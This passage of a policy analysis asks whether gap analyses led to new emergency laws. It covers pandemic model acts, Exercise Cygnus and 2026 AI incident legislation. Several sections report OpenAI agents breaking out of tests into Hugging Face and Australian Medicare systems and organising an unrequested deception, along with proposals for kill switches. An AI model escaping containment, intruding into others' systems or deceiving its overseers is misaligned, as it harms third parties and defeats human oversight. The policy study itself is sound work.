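Wiener also wrote SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach. He may be right, but he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so. The emergency office told the same outlet that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. That fairly describes what the legislature chose, but the critics are concerned about a much rarer kind of incident, in which a developer's own models attack someone else. There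 are now proposals to amend the law.

### Is it the wrong lesson?

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) objects to the conclusions that many people drew from the breach. She argues that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement because it presented a failure to contain the models as proof of their capability. People who warn about rogue AI then repeated the company's version, and their alarm made the product sound even more impressive. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype". Klonick worries that it leads legislators to pass the wrong laws, which are hard to repeal. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. In her view, the breach showed that a company had switched off its own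 safeguards and contained its models badly, with no outside oversight. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests.

The timeline supports her view of kill switches. OpenAI could already stop its own models, and it did once it knew what they were doing. Between 10 and 19 July its security team did not know, and a government with the power to order a shutdown would not have known either. Her preferred measures also match the gaps in California's law quite closely. But she overstates the contrast between these measures and the kill switch bill, because by her own account the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents.

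Klonick is less convincing when she says that the evidence shows only ordinary firms cutting corners. She was writing on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. According to CyberScoop, the report called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models pursued aims their developer did not intend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. A stronger test environment would contain such a tendency but would not remove it. Klonick could fairly reply that this is again OpenAI's account, but the outside investigators also found agents organising a deception that nobody had asked for. The late-May sightings do lend support to her explanation, since a more careful company would have followed them up.

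Her objection shows why scenario writers should start the timeline well before the crisis. If the story begins when the agents are already loose, the obvious gap is the lack of a power to shut them down. If it begins weeks earlier, when a manager approves a test with reduced safeguards, the analyst will ask who outside the company could have inspected the test or even known about it. Both versions are accurate, but they lead to different recommendations.

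### How far one event goes

The breach showed that the harm requirement in SB 53 excludes events that many legislators, on reflection, want to hear about. Before July, an opponent could have called such an event hypothetical. The meaning of the deception category remains unsettled, because no court has ruled on it and the emergency office did not discuss it.

It also reveals little about how reliable scenario analysis is. Even if an analyst had predicted this gap exactly, one success could not exclude, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a method that finds the relevant gap only 5% of the time. After five successes in five independent events, the lowest success rate that could not be excluded would be about 55% (0.05 to the power of one fifth). In this case there was no prediction to score, and the lawyers who traced the breach through the statutes already knew the outcome.

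Other recent incidents don't add much independent evidence. An Anthropic manager told the California hearing that, after OpenAI's announcement, the company searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. One of the models was not a frontier model, which confirms that the computing threshold can matter. Otherwise the cases resemble the Hugging Face breach, with intrusions during tests and no reported injuries, so they mostly test the same few words of the definition. They are also only the cases that companies found and chose to disclose.

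The breach tested duties to report and, to a small extent, powers to investigate. It did not test direction powers, because no official had to order OpenAI to stop anything. The breach therefore provides no evidence on whether the British emergency regulations or the American export rules would work against an escaped model.

A fairer test will be possible from January, when the same definition takes effect in New York and Illinois. An analyst could publish a prediction now that if a developer's agents break into another company's systems in 2027 and nobody is hurt, the developer's lawyers will be able to argue in all three states that the incident need not be reported, unless the legislatures change the wording first.

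## Whether pandemic reviews led to new laws

Identifying a legal gap is of little use unless someone closes it. Public health lawyers reported gaps in American emergency law before the attacks of 2001, and state legislatures have since passed many laws on the subject, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reports caused the laws.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a state's lawyers report in 2000 that its quarantine statute is unusable, and the legislature replaces it in 2002. The September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters, and federal money for states that prepared for bioterrorism all came between the report and the new statute. Any of these might have led the legislature to replace the statute even without the report.

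Four kinds of evidence can help to separate the causes:

- Dated drafts. If a clause existed before the crisis and turns up in the law afterwards, the crisis didn't produce the clause, though it may be the reason the clause passed.
- Borrowed wording. This shows where a legislature got its text, but the legislature might have written something similar without it.
- Legislators' own statements about what they used. These are direct, but politicians may prefer to credit expert advice than panic or a federal grant.
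- Comparison with places that held no review. National events and federal grants affect every state, so they can't easily explain why only some states changed their laws. But a state that commissions a review may already want reform.

### The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act

The first anthrax diagnosis in the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people, came on 4 October. Within days, CDC's general counsel asked a centre run by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to write a model law that states could adapt. Gostin (2002), the lead drafter, recalls in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* that the centre had only weeks to produce a first draft. The centre published that draft on 23 October and a revised version on 21 December.

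Some of the Act's provisions apply all the time. States must plan for emergencies, and doctors, pharmacists, vets and laboratories must report suspicious illnesses within 24 hours. Officials need a governor's emergency declaration before they can take over or close buildings, obtain medical supplies, waive licensing rules for health workers, or examine, vaccinate, isolate or quarantine people. A governor can declare an emergency over an illness that results from bioterrorism or from a new or previously controlled infectious agent or toxin, and is very likely to cause many deaths or serious disabilities, or to expose a large number of people to serious future harm.

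The anthrax letters explain the timing of the model act, but much of its content was older. Gostin's team drew on existing state laws, on the TOPOFF and Dark Winter exercises, and on a meeting of experts near Chicago in April 2001, five months before the attacks. Gostin had also co-written a long critique of state infectious disease law in 1999. The Heritage Foundation's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, a hostile commentary, mentions earlier articles of this kind under the heading "A hidden agenda", but their dates are better read as evidence that the reviewers had found the problem before the crisis.

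By 1 October 2002, according to Gostin, 36 states and the District of Columbia had introduced bills based on the Model Act, and 20 states and the District had passed one or were expected to do so shortly. In May 2003, a witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the totals had reached 39 and 22, again with the District. These totals count any law based on the Act "in whole or part", so a state that enacted most of it counts the same as one that borrowed a definition, and the totals can't show which parts were popular. One part that lasted in some states is the separate declaration of a public health emergency. The Network for Public Health Law's 50-state survey, *Emergency Declaration Authorities* (2022), gives such declarations their own column and names the Model Act as one possible basis for them.

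Legislators' accounts help explain the totals. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lawmakers Not Keen on Model Public Health Law* (2001) reports that lawmakers from nearly a dozen states went through the first draft line by line on 5 December 2001 and called it "bad" legislation. Chris Steineger, a Kansas senator, thought it would be better received as a checklist than as a bill. David Matsuura, a Hawaii senator, had already used it as a checklist to draft two bills, one of which updated an 1869 quarantine law. This is good evidence that the Act influenced Hawaii's drafting and that a state on Gostin's list might have adopted only a small part of it.

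A bill's wording can show that it had more than one cause. Gostin describes the Model Act's purpose as the "detection, management and containment of public health emergencies". *Senate Bill 2758* (Nunnelee, 2006) proposed an "Emergency Health Powers Act" for Mississippi. Its findings use almost the same phrase, but include hurricanes and tornadoes among the dangers. The phrase very probably came from the Model Act, and the mention of hurricanes from Katrina, which had struck the state the previous August.

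### The civil liberties objection

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a libertarian group, said the Act "turns governors into dictators". Academics at Boston University compared it to Soviet public health, with "lots of power and no standards for applying it". AIDS organisations feared that officials would use it to detain people with HIV. Steineger objected to compulsory vaccination and to the taking of property without compensation.

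Gostin replied that the Act contained more safeguards than most of the state laws it would replace. Officials had to use the least restrictive form of quarantine that would work, and anyone they confined could go to court with an appointed lawyer. Officials could isolate or quarantine people who refused a vaccine but could not vaccinate them by force. The state would pay for property it took over for public use, though not for property it closed or destroyed as a danger to health.

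This is a strong reply as a comparison with the old statutes, but the critics had improved the text. The October draft let a legislature end an emergency only after 60 days and by a two-thirds vote, while the December draft let a simple majority do so at any time. The drafters also removed criminal penalties for people who disobeyed orders on vaccination, treatment or isolation.

To reassure AIDS organisations and others, the drafters also made clear that the Act did not cover established diseases such as HIV and influenza. In an influenza pandemic, a governor's lawyers would therefore have had to argue that the new strain was a "novel" agent. They might well have won, but an analyst who tested the December draft against an influenza scenario would have noted that the scope of its trigger was open to dispute.

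In *Standardizing States of Emergency*, Tolman (2022) compares four model public health laws. She finds that their developers stressed objectivity, flexibility and representativeness to win political acceptance, with varying success. The 2001 drafters were weakest on representativeness, because they had apparently not consulted state legislators before circulating the text.

### A comparison of four states

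The best evidence on causation concerns a slower project, the Turning Point Model State Public Health Act of September 2003. The act covered the everyday powers of health agencies as well as emergencies. In *Transitions in State Public Health Law*, Meier, Hodge and Gebbie (2009) traced what happened to the act in four states. They interviewed at least ten people in each state and checked the interviews against draft bills and letters.

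| State | Gap analysis | Result | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Yes | Reformed statute | SARS, support from the governor |
| Wisconsin | Yes | Reformed statute | A committee chair's backing, a local campaign |
| Nebraska | Yes | New quarantine and isolation regulations | Bioterrorism funding, no champion in the legislature |
| South Carolina | No | No reform | Opposition from the health department's lawyers |

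Wisconsin is a clear example of a review leading to a statute. The chair of the Assembly's public health committee asked for a gap analysis as soon as the model was released. The analysis set each section of the model beside the state's existing law and gave options for amending that law. The chair later introduced the bill.

Alaska's experience is closer to scenario-based work. The state's lawyers concluded that its law was inadequate for a SARS outbreak, and officials used this conclusion to persuade legislators. Earlier bills from the minority party had copied most of the model and failed. The successful bill had the governor's support and used shorter, more general language. Its drafters had discussed that language with the state's civil liberties union.

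The table may overstate the effect of gap analysis, because cause and effect may be reversed in South Carolina. Officials there did no gap analysis because they already thought their law was good enough, and the state had passed an emergency health law in 2002. Meier and colleagues found no single decisive factor. Hodge had helped to draft the Turning Point Act. The reviews mostly compared laws with a model text, so they are only indirect evidence for analysis that starts from a scenario.

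In all four states, people worried that opening the health statutes to amendment would give opponents a chance to weaken them. This fear helped end the South Carolina effort and was one reason to use regulations instead of a bill in Nebraska.

### Exercise Cygnus and the Coronavirus Act

Britain has a better-documented case. Exercise Cygnus tested the response to a severe influenza pandemic on 18 to 20 October 2016, the dates given in Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). More than 950 people took part in the exercise and the preparations for it. It had four main findings:

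- The country needed a single plan showing how all the organisations involved would work together.
- Changes to legislation and regulations could make the response easier.
- Planners needed to know more about how the public would react.
- Services such as social care lacked the capacity to cope with a surge in demand.

In response to the exercise's finding on legislation, officials drafted a bill to keep until a pandemic came. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), a draft dated 21 January 2020, has 22 clauses. They would have let regulators register extra nurses in an emergency, relaxed the rules on care assessments and death certificates, protected health workers against negligence claims, allowed the early release of prisoners, and let ministers close schools.

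This draft, prompted by a finding from an exercise, became part of a statute. On 9 March, *Covid-19*, an internal Cabinet Office paper (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), reported that the draft had "formed the basis" of the coronavirus bill. Departments had been asked to check that measures they had previously discarded were still unnecessary, and to say what else the new virus might require. The paper gave 31 March as the target for the bill to become law, which it did on the 25th. Because the paper predates the Act, it is stronger evidence of the draft's role than a minister's later claim would be.

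But none of the clause headings in the January draft mentions public gatherings or people's movements. Parliament added powers over gatherings and potentially infectious people in March, but ministers used the 1984 public health Act for the lockdown itself, as Sinclair points out. The omission from the January draft is unsurprising because Cygnus was not designed to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The bill therefore dealt mainly with the consequences of a virus that planners did not expect to contain.

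Parliament would almost certainly have passed a coronavirus law without Cygnus. The exercise probably made the Coronavirus Act quicker to write and more thorough on subjects such as death registration, which officials starting from scratch in March might have forgotten. Some legal scholars would question whether there was much of a gap to fill, since Moosavian, Walker and Blick argue that the Civil Contingencies Act was the best-designed law for the emergency and that the reasons for not using it "should not be tolerated". They have a good case for the first weeks, but a separate Act was more practical for measures that had to last many months, because emergency regulations have a 30-day limit.

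Work on many of the other lessons from Cygnus was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. In a government tally published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) and apparently compiled in the spring of 2020, eight lessons were listed as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. Officials had paused the overall plan so that they could prepare for a possible no-deal Brexit, and had also paused work on expanding social care. In November 2019, the board overseeing the programme heard that the capacity to manage excess deaths in some areas was probably well below what planners had assumed. According to the October 2020 statement, the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each", which may be literally true but does not show how much was incomplete.

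The bill may have got further than the care plans because it took fewer people to prepare. A few lawyers could draft a clause about care homes without anyone having to recruit more carers. Ministers also didn't need to put the bill to a vote until the emergency came, so they avoided an argument in Parliament, but MPs then had only days to examine it.

### Reviews with no clear result

The CDC-sponsored Social Distancing Law Project is harder to assess because there appears to be no published study of which of its 26 jurisdictions later amended their laws, though some may have. Since missing powers had not been the main problem, a successful project might have produced more training and better plans but few new statutes.

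A follow-up would still be feasible. The project assessed 24 states, leaving 26 for comparison. Researchers could look for amendments to the laws on quarantine, school closure and mass gatherings between 2007 and 2019, before Covid-19 changed the politics. They should analyse the first 15 states separately from the nine that volunteered later, because the volunteers may have been keener on reform. They could also check whether each state's amendments matched gaps its own lawyers had reported.

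The 2009 influenza pandemic also led to reviews. *Public Health Preparedness Laws and Policies* (2011) cites a workshop report from the association of county and city health officials and a study of policy barriers by the association of state health officials, both from 2010.

Particular laws are hard to connect to these reviews. In 2013 Congress let states temporarily reassign federally funded health staff during an emergency, which would have been useful in 2009, but it did so while renewing a preparedness law that needed renewal anyway. At least one problem from 2009 remained common. Minnesota's governor had no express power to suspend statutes during that pandemic, and the governors of 15 states had no such power in 2017. Without a similar count from 2009, we can't tell how many states fixed the problem in between.

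### After Covid-19

Covid-19 led to far more legislation than any of these reviews did, and most of it limited emergency health powers. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023) reports that between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills to change these powers. They enacted 191 of them, in 43 states and the District of Columbia, seven over a governor's veto. All but 17 of the enacted bills constrained the powers.

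Not all of the 43 states placed lasting restrictions on their health officials. By 20 May 2022, 21 states had new limits on emergency health orders by the governor or other state executives, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Nearly Half of All States Have Now Passed Laws Limiting Authority* (2022). Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues later found 65 laws in 24 states whose restrictions would outlast the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Stanford Health Policy (2024), these laws banned vaccine requirements or proof of vaccination in four states, banned mask mandates in five, limited officials' ability to close businesses in seven, and limited restrictions on religious gatherings in 11.

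Other laws changed who has to approve an order. In North Dakota, the state health commissioner can no longer issue statewide disease control orders unless the governor has declared an emergency (ASTHO, 2022). In Texas, the legislature must approve any renewal of a public health disaster that the commissioner has declared.

Model bills may have contributed to these restrictions too. The Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021) attributes many of them to a campaign by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators. This claim needs the same kinds of evidence as a claim about the 2001 Act. The council may have supplied the text, but after a year of closures many legislators would have wanted to limit health officials' powers even without the council.

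Mello and her colleagues argue that legislatures should have made officials more accountable instead of weakening their powers. Emergency laws are broad because nobody knows in advance what an emergency will require. If officials used their discretion badly, the remedy is a better procedure, such as requiring them to explain each order, rather than a ban on measures that the next disease may call for. A ban on mask mandates, for example, would still apply if the next virus were far deadlier.

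Legislators could answer that explanations are a weak check on an official who can close churches for months, and that, unlike the drafters of 2001, they had seen these powers in use. This is a good argument for requiring legislators' consent after a fixed period, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because a legislature that can vote to end an order does not need to forbid it in advance. Nobody knows yet whether restricting officials' powers will lead to more deaths, since that depends on the next emergency.

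The older laws also had faults, some of which came from the scenarios they were written for. Mello and her colleagues say that state emergency laws were designed for short, local events such as a bioterrorist attack. Most did not clearly allow officials to restrict large numbers of people for long periods. A drafter in October 2001 had much more reason to plan for an anthrax attack than for a pandemic that lasted into a second winter.

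The Uniform Law Commission has since produced its own model act. Community Commons' *Public Health Emergency Authority Act* lists the bills based on it and gives its enactment history. The states appoint the commission's members, which may help it avoid the complaint legislators made in 2001, that outsiders had written a law for them without asking. As in 2002, a list of enactments will show how widely states have adopted the text, but not why each one did so.

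### Drafts that wait for a crisis

Reviews seem to have mostly influenced what a law contained and how soon it was ready, while emergencies largely determined whether it passed. *Promoting public health legal preparedness for emergencies* traces the first American call for this kind of reform to a 1988 Institute of Medicine report, and finds that lawmakers heeded it only after the attacks, SARS and Hurricane Katrina. The Cygnus bill was deliberately held back until a pandemic occurred.

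New York legislators had introduced a bill based on the Model Act by October 2002, but Gostin did not list the state among those that passed one. *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics* describes a report written during Covid-19 that still recommended a state emergency health powers act drawing on the 2001 model. It suggests that with a clear statute, the legislature might not have needed to give the governor broad emergency powers during the pandemic.

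Wisconsin and Alaska were exceptions to the pattern because they reformed their laws without a major outbreak of their own, although Alaska's officials used the fear of SARS to help their case. Fiction can occasionally prompt action too. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and then pushed for stronger defences, including a stockpile of medical supplies. Those were plans and purchases, though, which a president can pursue without persuading 50 state legislatures to change their laws.

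The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because drafts that became law are easier to find than drafts that officials wrote and forgot. Nobody has a list of the forgotten drafts, so the share of ready drafts that become law is unknown.

If a draft is eventually used, there may be little time to correct it. Officials had more than three years after Cygnus to ask what a pandemic bill would need if the government tried to stop the virus from spreading, while Hammond and Sweeney expected to have about three weeks when they wrote their paper.

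## Whether AI gap analyses have led to new laws

Legislatures have a much shorter record on AI than on pandemics. By 5 December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI incidents. Australia's government had promised a bill for 2027, the British Parliament had not finished considering its cyber security bill, and the US Congress was considering several proposals but had passed none. Claims about what caused these measures need the same evidence as claims about pandemic laws: dated drafts, borrowed wording, legislators' own statements, and comparisons with places that had no review.

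### Australia waits for a gap analysis

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, published an interim report on data and digital technology. Ministers had been considering mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI since the previous year. The Commission wanted them to pause that work until they had reviewed existing law for gaps. It expected AI to raise productivity considerably and worried that badly designed rules would slow its adoption. It thought existing laws, such as consumer protection law, already covered many of the harms people feared from AI, and it therefore saw new AI-specific law as a last resort.

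Reviewing existing laws before writing new ones is sensible, but it puts the burden of proof on people who want new rules, and a government can put off legislating for as long as the review is unfinished. Two weeks later, Good Ancestors offered its stress test as an answer. It didn't fit the question well, because the Commission wanted to know which laws fell short, and the survey mostly measured how many experts thought government measures were inadequate.

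The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law, much as the Commission had wanted. In April 2026, replying to a Senate committee that had recommended dedicated AI legislation, ministers repeated that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then, the stress test had been public for eight months, with no visible effect on the policy.

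That same month, Good Ancestors criticised the reliance on voluntary disclosure. Developers do not test their models in a standard way and often do not publish the results, so neither a minister nor a power company can judge what risks a model carries. The charity contrasted this with telecommunications equipment, which manufacturers build to specifications that others can check. Its argument and the Commission's could both be right, because existing law may well be good enough to punish a harm after it happens while giving officials no way to see it coming.

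### Faster directions for critical infrastructure

One Australian reform was already under way in spring 2026, when the government consulted on changes to Part 3 of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which lets a minister direct the companies that run critical infrastructure. Before giving a direction, the minister needed a formal adverse security assessment under section 32 and had to exhaust other regulatory options. These conditions could make the power too slow for an AI emergency. The government proposed that the minister should only have to "obtain and consider" advice, and that the requirement to exhaust other options should be softened. It also proposed letting the minister restrict a risky supplier's products across a whole sector.

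Good Ancestors supported these changes because a compromised model used in several sectors could cause cascading harm within hours. But the charity was responding to existing proposals, and it described them as removing practical barriers to dealing with national security threats in general. The stress test may have given ministers another argument for the changes, but there is no evidence that it prompted the proposals. The changes were still proposals on 30 April, and it is unclear whether Parliament has since passed them.

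The charity also asked for a system for reporting AI incidents and near misses, which could start with voluntary reports to an existing agency. It pointed out that Australia already requires serious aircraft incidents to be reported.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into four government systems, including a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI realised this in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI gave notice in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

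Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the government's response on 10 November. It would include mandatory safety and security obligations, changes to the criminal law, and a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to enforce "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies.

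Three of the recommendations address gaps that an analyst would recognise:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents such as "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". It does not require anyone to have been hurt, so it avoids the main weakness of California's definition.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging reports of incidents and near misses, for example by limiting how the government may use what a company discloses.
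- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, including an offence for a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct" and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Under the cautiously worded recommendations, agencies are to "consider" and "explore" these options. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027, so none of it was law when they announced it.

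A reporter asked Albanese whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, and he did not answer directly. The six obligations the government is considering suggest a mixed answer. A duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents would probably have produced a report in August, about a month before the email but two months after the breach, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Two other obligations, to keep security controls in place during development and to allow independent evaluation of models, might have prevented the breach or exposed the weakness beforehand. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people capable of testing models and investigating incidents.

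A criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps would be more useful, though for a different problem. Criminal law often depends on what someone knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the breach. The offence would let a prosecutor look at the company's precautions instead, but it would still be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are mostly in America.

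### What changed Australian ministers' minds

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says that the OpenAI incident "triggered" the review. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the AI safety regulator as a response to the breach.

The breach may have accelerated a change that had already begun. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, treats the breach as support for a position the prime minister already held. Ministers had also had the example of Hugging Face since July. Still, a year of expert opinion had not persuaded the government to promise a regulator, but it promised one within two months of learning that an agent had been inside its own systems.

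The evidence is weaker on where the proposals came from. In April, Good Ancestors had called for incidents and near misses to be reported, and in November the review recommended something similar. But California and the European Union already had reporting duties, and near-miss reporting is common in aviation. No distinctive phrase or provision in the recommendations identifies Good Ancestors' work as their source.

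The charity's warning that the government would lack the information to recognise an AI threat was partly borne out when the government went about three months without knowing that an AI agent had entered its websites. The warning was too general to count as a prediction of this breach, but it correctly identified the kind of gap involved.

### A shutdown clause in Britain

The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it has repeatedly delayed the bill. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had written its 34 proposals for that bill, so there was no obvious other bill to put them in. Some MPs tried to add emergency powers to the cyber security bill instead.

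The most ambitious attempt was new clause 12, or NC12, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent supported it. The clause would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

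1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
2. An AI system has caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

In the fictional British weekend, the clause would help most with the Berkshire data centre. Officials would not have to find out whether the agent had been hijacked or had malfunctioned, because the second condition covers both. The clause would also require data centres to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and take part in regular exercises. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act already allows ministers to isolate the building, but someone would first have to draft regulations, possibly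 at a weekend. NC12 would allow a faster response if ministers had already made regulations under it.

The clause would not help officials get the developer's logs at hour 6, because it contains no power to demand information during an emergency. It might also give the minister no power to act in a second scenario, in which a developer's unreleased research model escapes from a British data centre and attacks a hospital. The clause treats an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, and an unreleased model is available to neither. Yet the clause was written for almost exactly this kind of emergency. The drafters plainly had such systems in mind, because another subsection would require regular reports to Parliament on AI that can "escape human oversight".

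The safeguards are better than those in Part 2 in some respects. Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to lay before Parliament a report explaining the direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials closed premises or switched off systems themselves to enforce the rules, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

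However, the right to apply to the High Court covers only those enforcement powers, not the original direction. An operator that obeyed at once in a false alarm would have no express route to compensation under the clause, while one that forced officials to enter and shut down its systems would. The operator's customers, such as a bank with its systems in the same building, would have no express remedy either. A standing channel for shutting down data centres would also be a tempting target for hackers. The government might also object, as it told the sponsor of another AI amendment, that the bill is technology-neutral, though a power to shut down dangerous AI would be hard to write without mentioning AI.

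On 3 June 2026 the Commons had not yet considered NC12. The bill later went to the Lords and was still going through Parliament on 5 December, so neither NC12 nor any other part of the bill was law.

Sobel tabled the clause before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. The clause came after the Centre's report, which had also called for emergency powers and exercises, but Sobel's explanatory statement does not mention the Centre. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, put a copy of the clause on its website, and one subsection refers to "superintelligent AI". This may point to the campaign's influence, but hosting the clause is weak evidence that ControlAI drafted it. It is therefore plausible, but unproved, that gap analysis influenced the amendment.

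The Cabinet Office invited views on the Civil Contingencies Act in 2026, ahead of a review planned for 2027. The AI studies probably did not prompt this, because the government reviews the Act about every five years and last did so in 2022. The review could still be an opportunity to write AI scenarios into the planning for Part 2.

### How California got its law

California is the only one of these places where a legislator credited an expert analysis for provisions that became law. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a working group of AI experts, which reported in June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest developers. The new provisions drew on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

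The order of events fits Wiener's explanation, which he gave before the bill passed. He also had a tactical reason to give it, since he needed the signature of the governor who had convened the group and vetoed his last bill. Even so, the report probably made some difference. The more important limitation is that the group made general recommendations on AI policy and did not examine how California's statutes would apply in a specific emergency. SB 53 is therefore good evidence that expert advice can shape an AI law, but it provides little evidence about scenario-based analysis.

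The report's influence also had limits. Two months after Wiener's announcement, amendments made in response to the bill's opponents added a requirement of actual harm to some of the reporting categories. A working group can propose a reporting duty, but it has no vote when legislators negotiate what companies must report. New York and Illinois then adopted laws with the same definition, so their reporting duties have the same gap.

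### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that developers are still training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for possible serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

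Some people suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier while resisting state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

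The suspicion is reasonable but easy to overstate. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a start-up would not have to meet the new requirements unless California also lowered that threshold. The cost might hurt a mid-sized rival more. Kimura thought the changes could help OpenAI and still be necessary. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation, and its request let it appear responsible about an incident it had caused.

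Its motives matter less than whether the wording would work. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" would extend it to failed attempts. That is better than a law that applies only after an injury. But the definition might miss warning signs like those of late May, since agents can exchange messages and reach the internet without breaking through another organisation's security. It would also exclude a model that tampered with OpenAI's internal systems, although the request for stronger cybersecurity would help prevent that. A legislator could fix this by removing the definition's reference to third parties.

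Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, made fun of the company's claim that it had supported the bill, but he welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. Legislators may have learned more about this risk from the breach and OpenAI's admission than they would have from another report.

The request came very late in California's legislative session, and it is unclear whether any amendment passed. According to The Next Web, the state has to revisit SB 53 every year, so analysts will have regular chances to present gaps even without a new incident.

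### The bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. She spent months negotiating the draft with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The announcement concerned an advance in capability and came before the summer's incidents.

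On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte, Trahan and others proposed the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk that would vary with a developer's size. The bill was probably not a reaction to the breach, since its sponsors could hardly have written all of that in two days, and Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier draft in June.

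The AI Kill Switch Act looks much more like a direct reaction to OpenAI's disclosure. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, unveiled it the next day, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the two. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It would therefore give officials a power to direct developers that they lacked.

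The incidents did not quickly lead to a new law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate, citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws.

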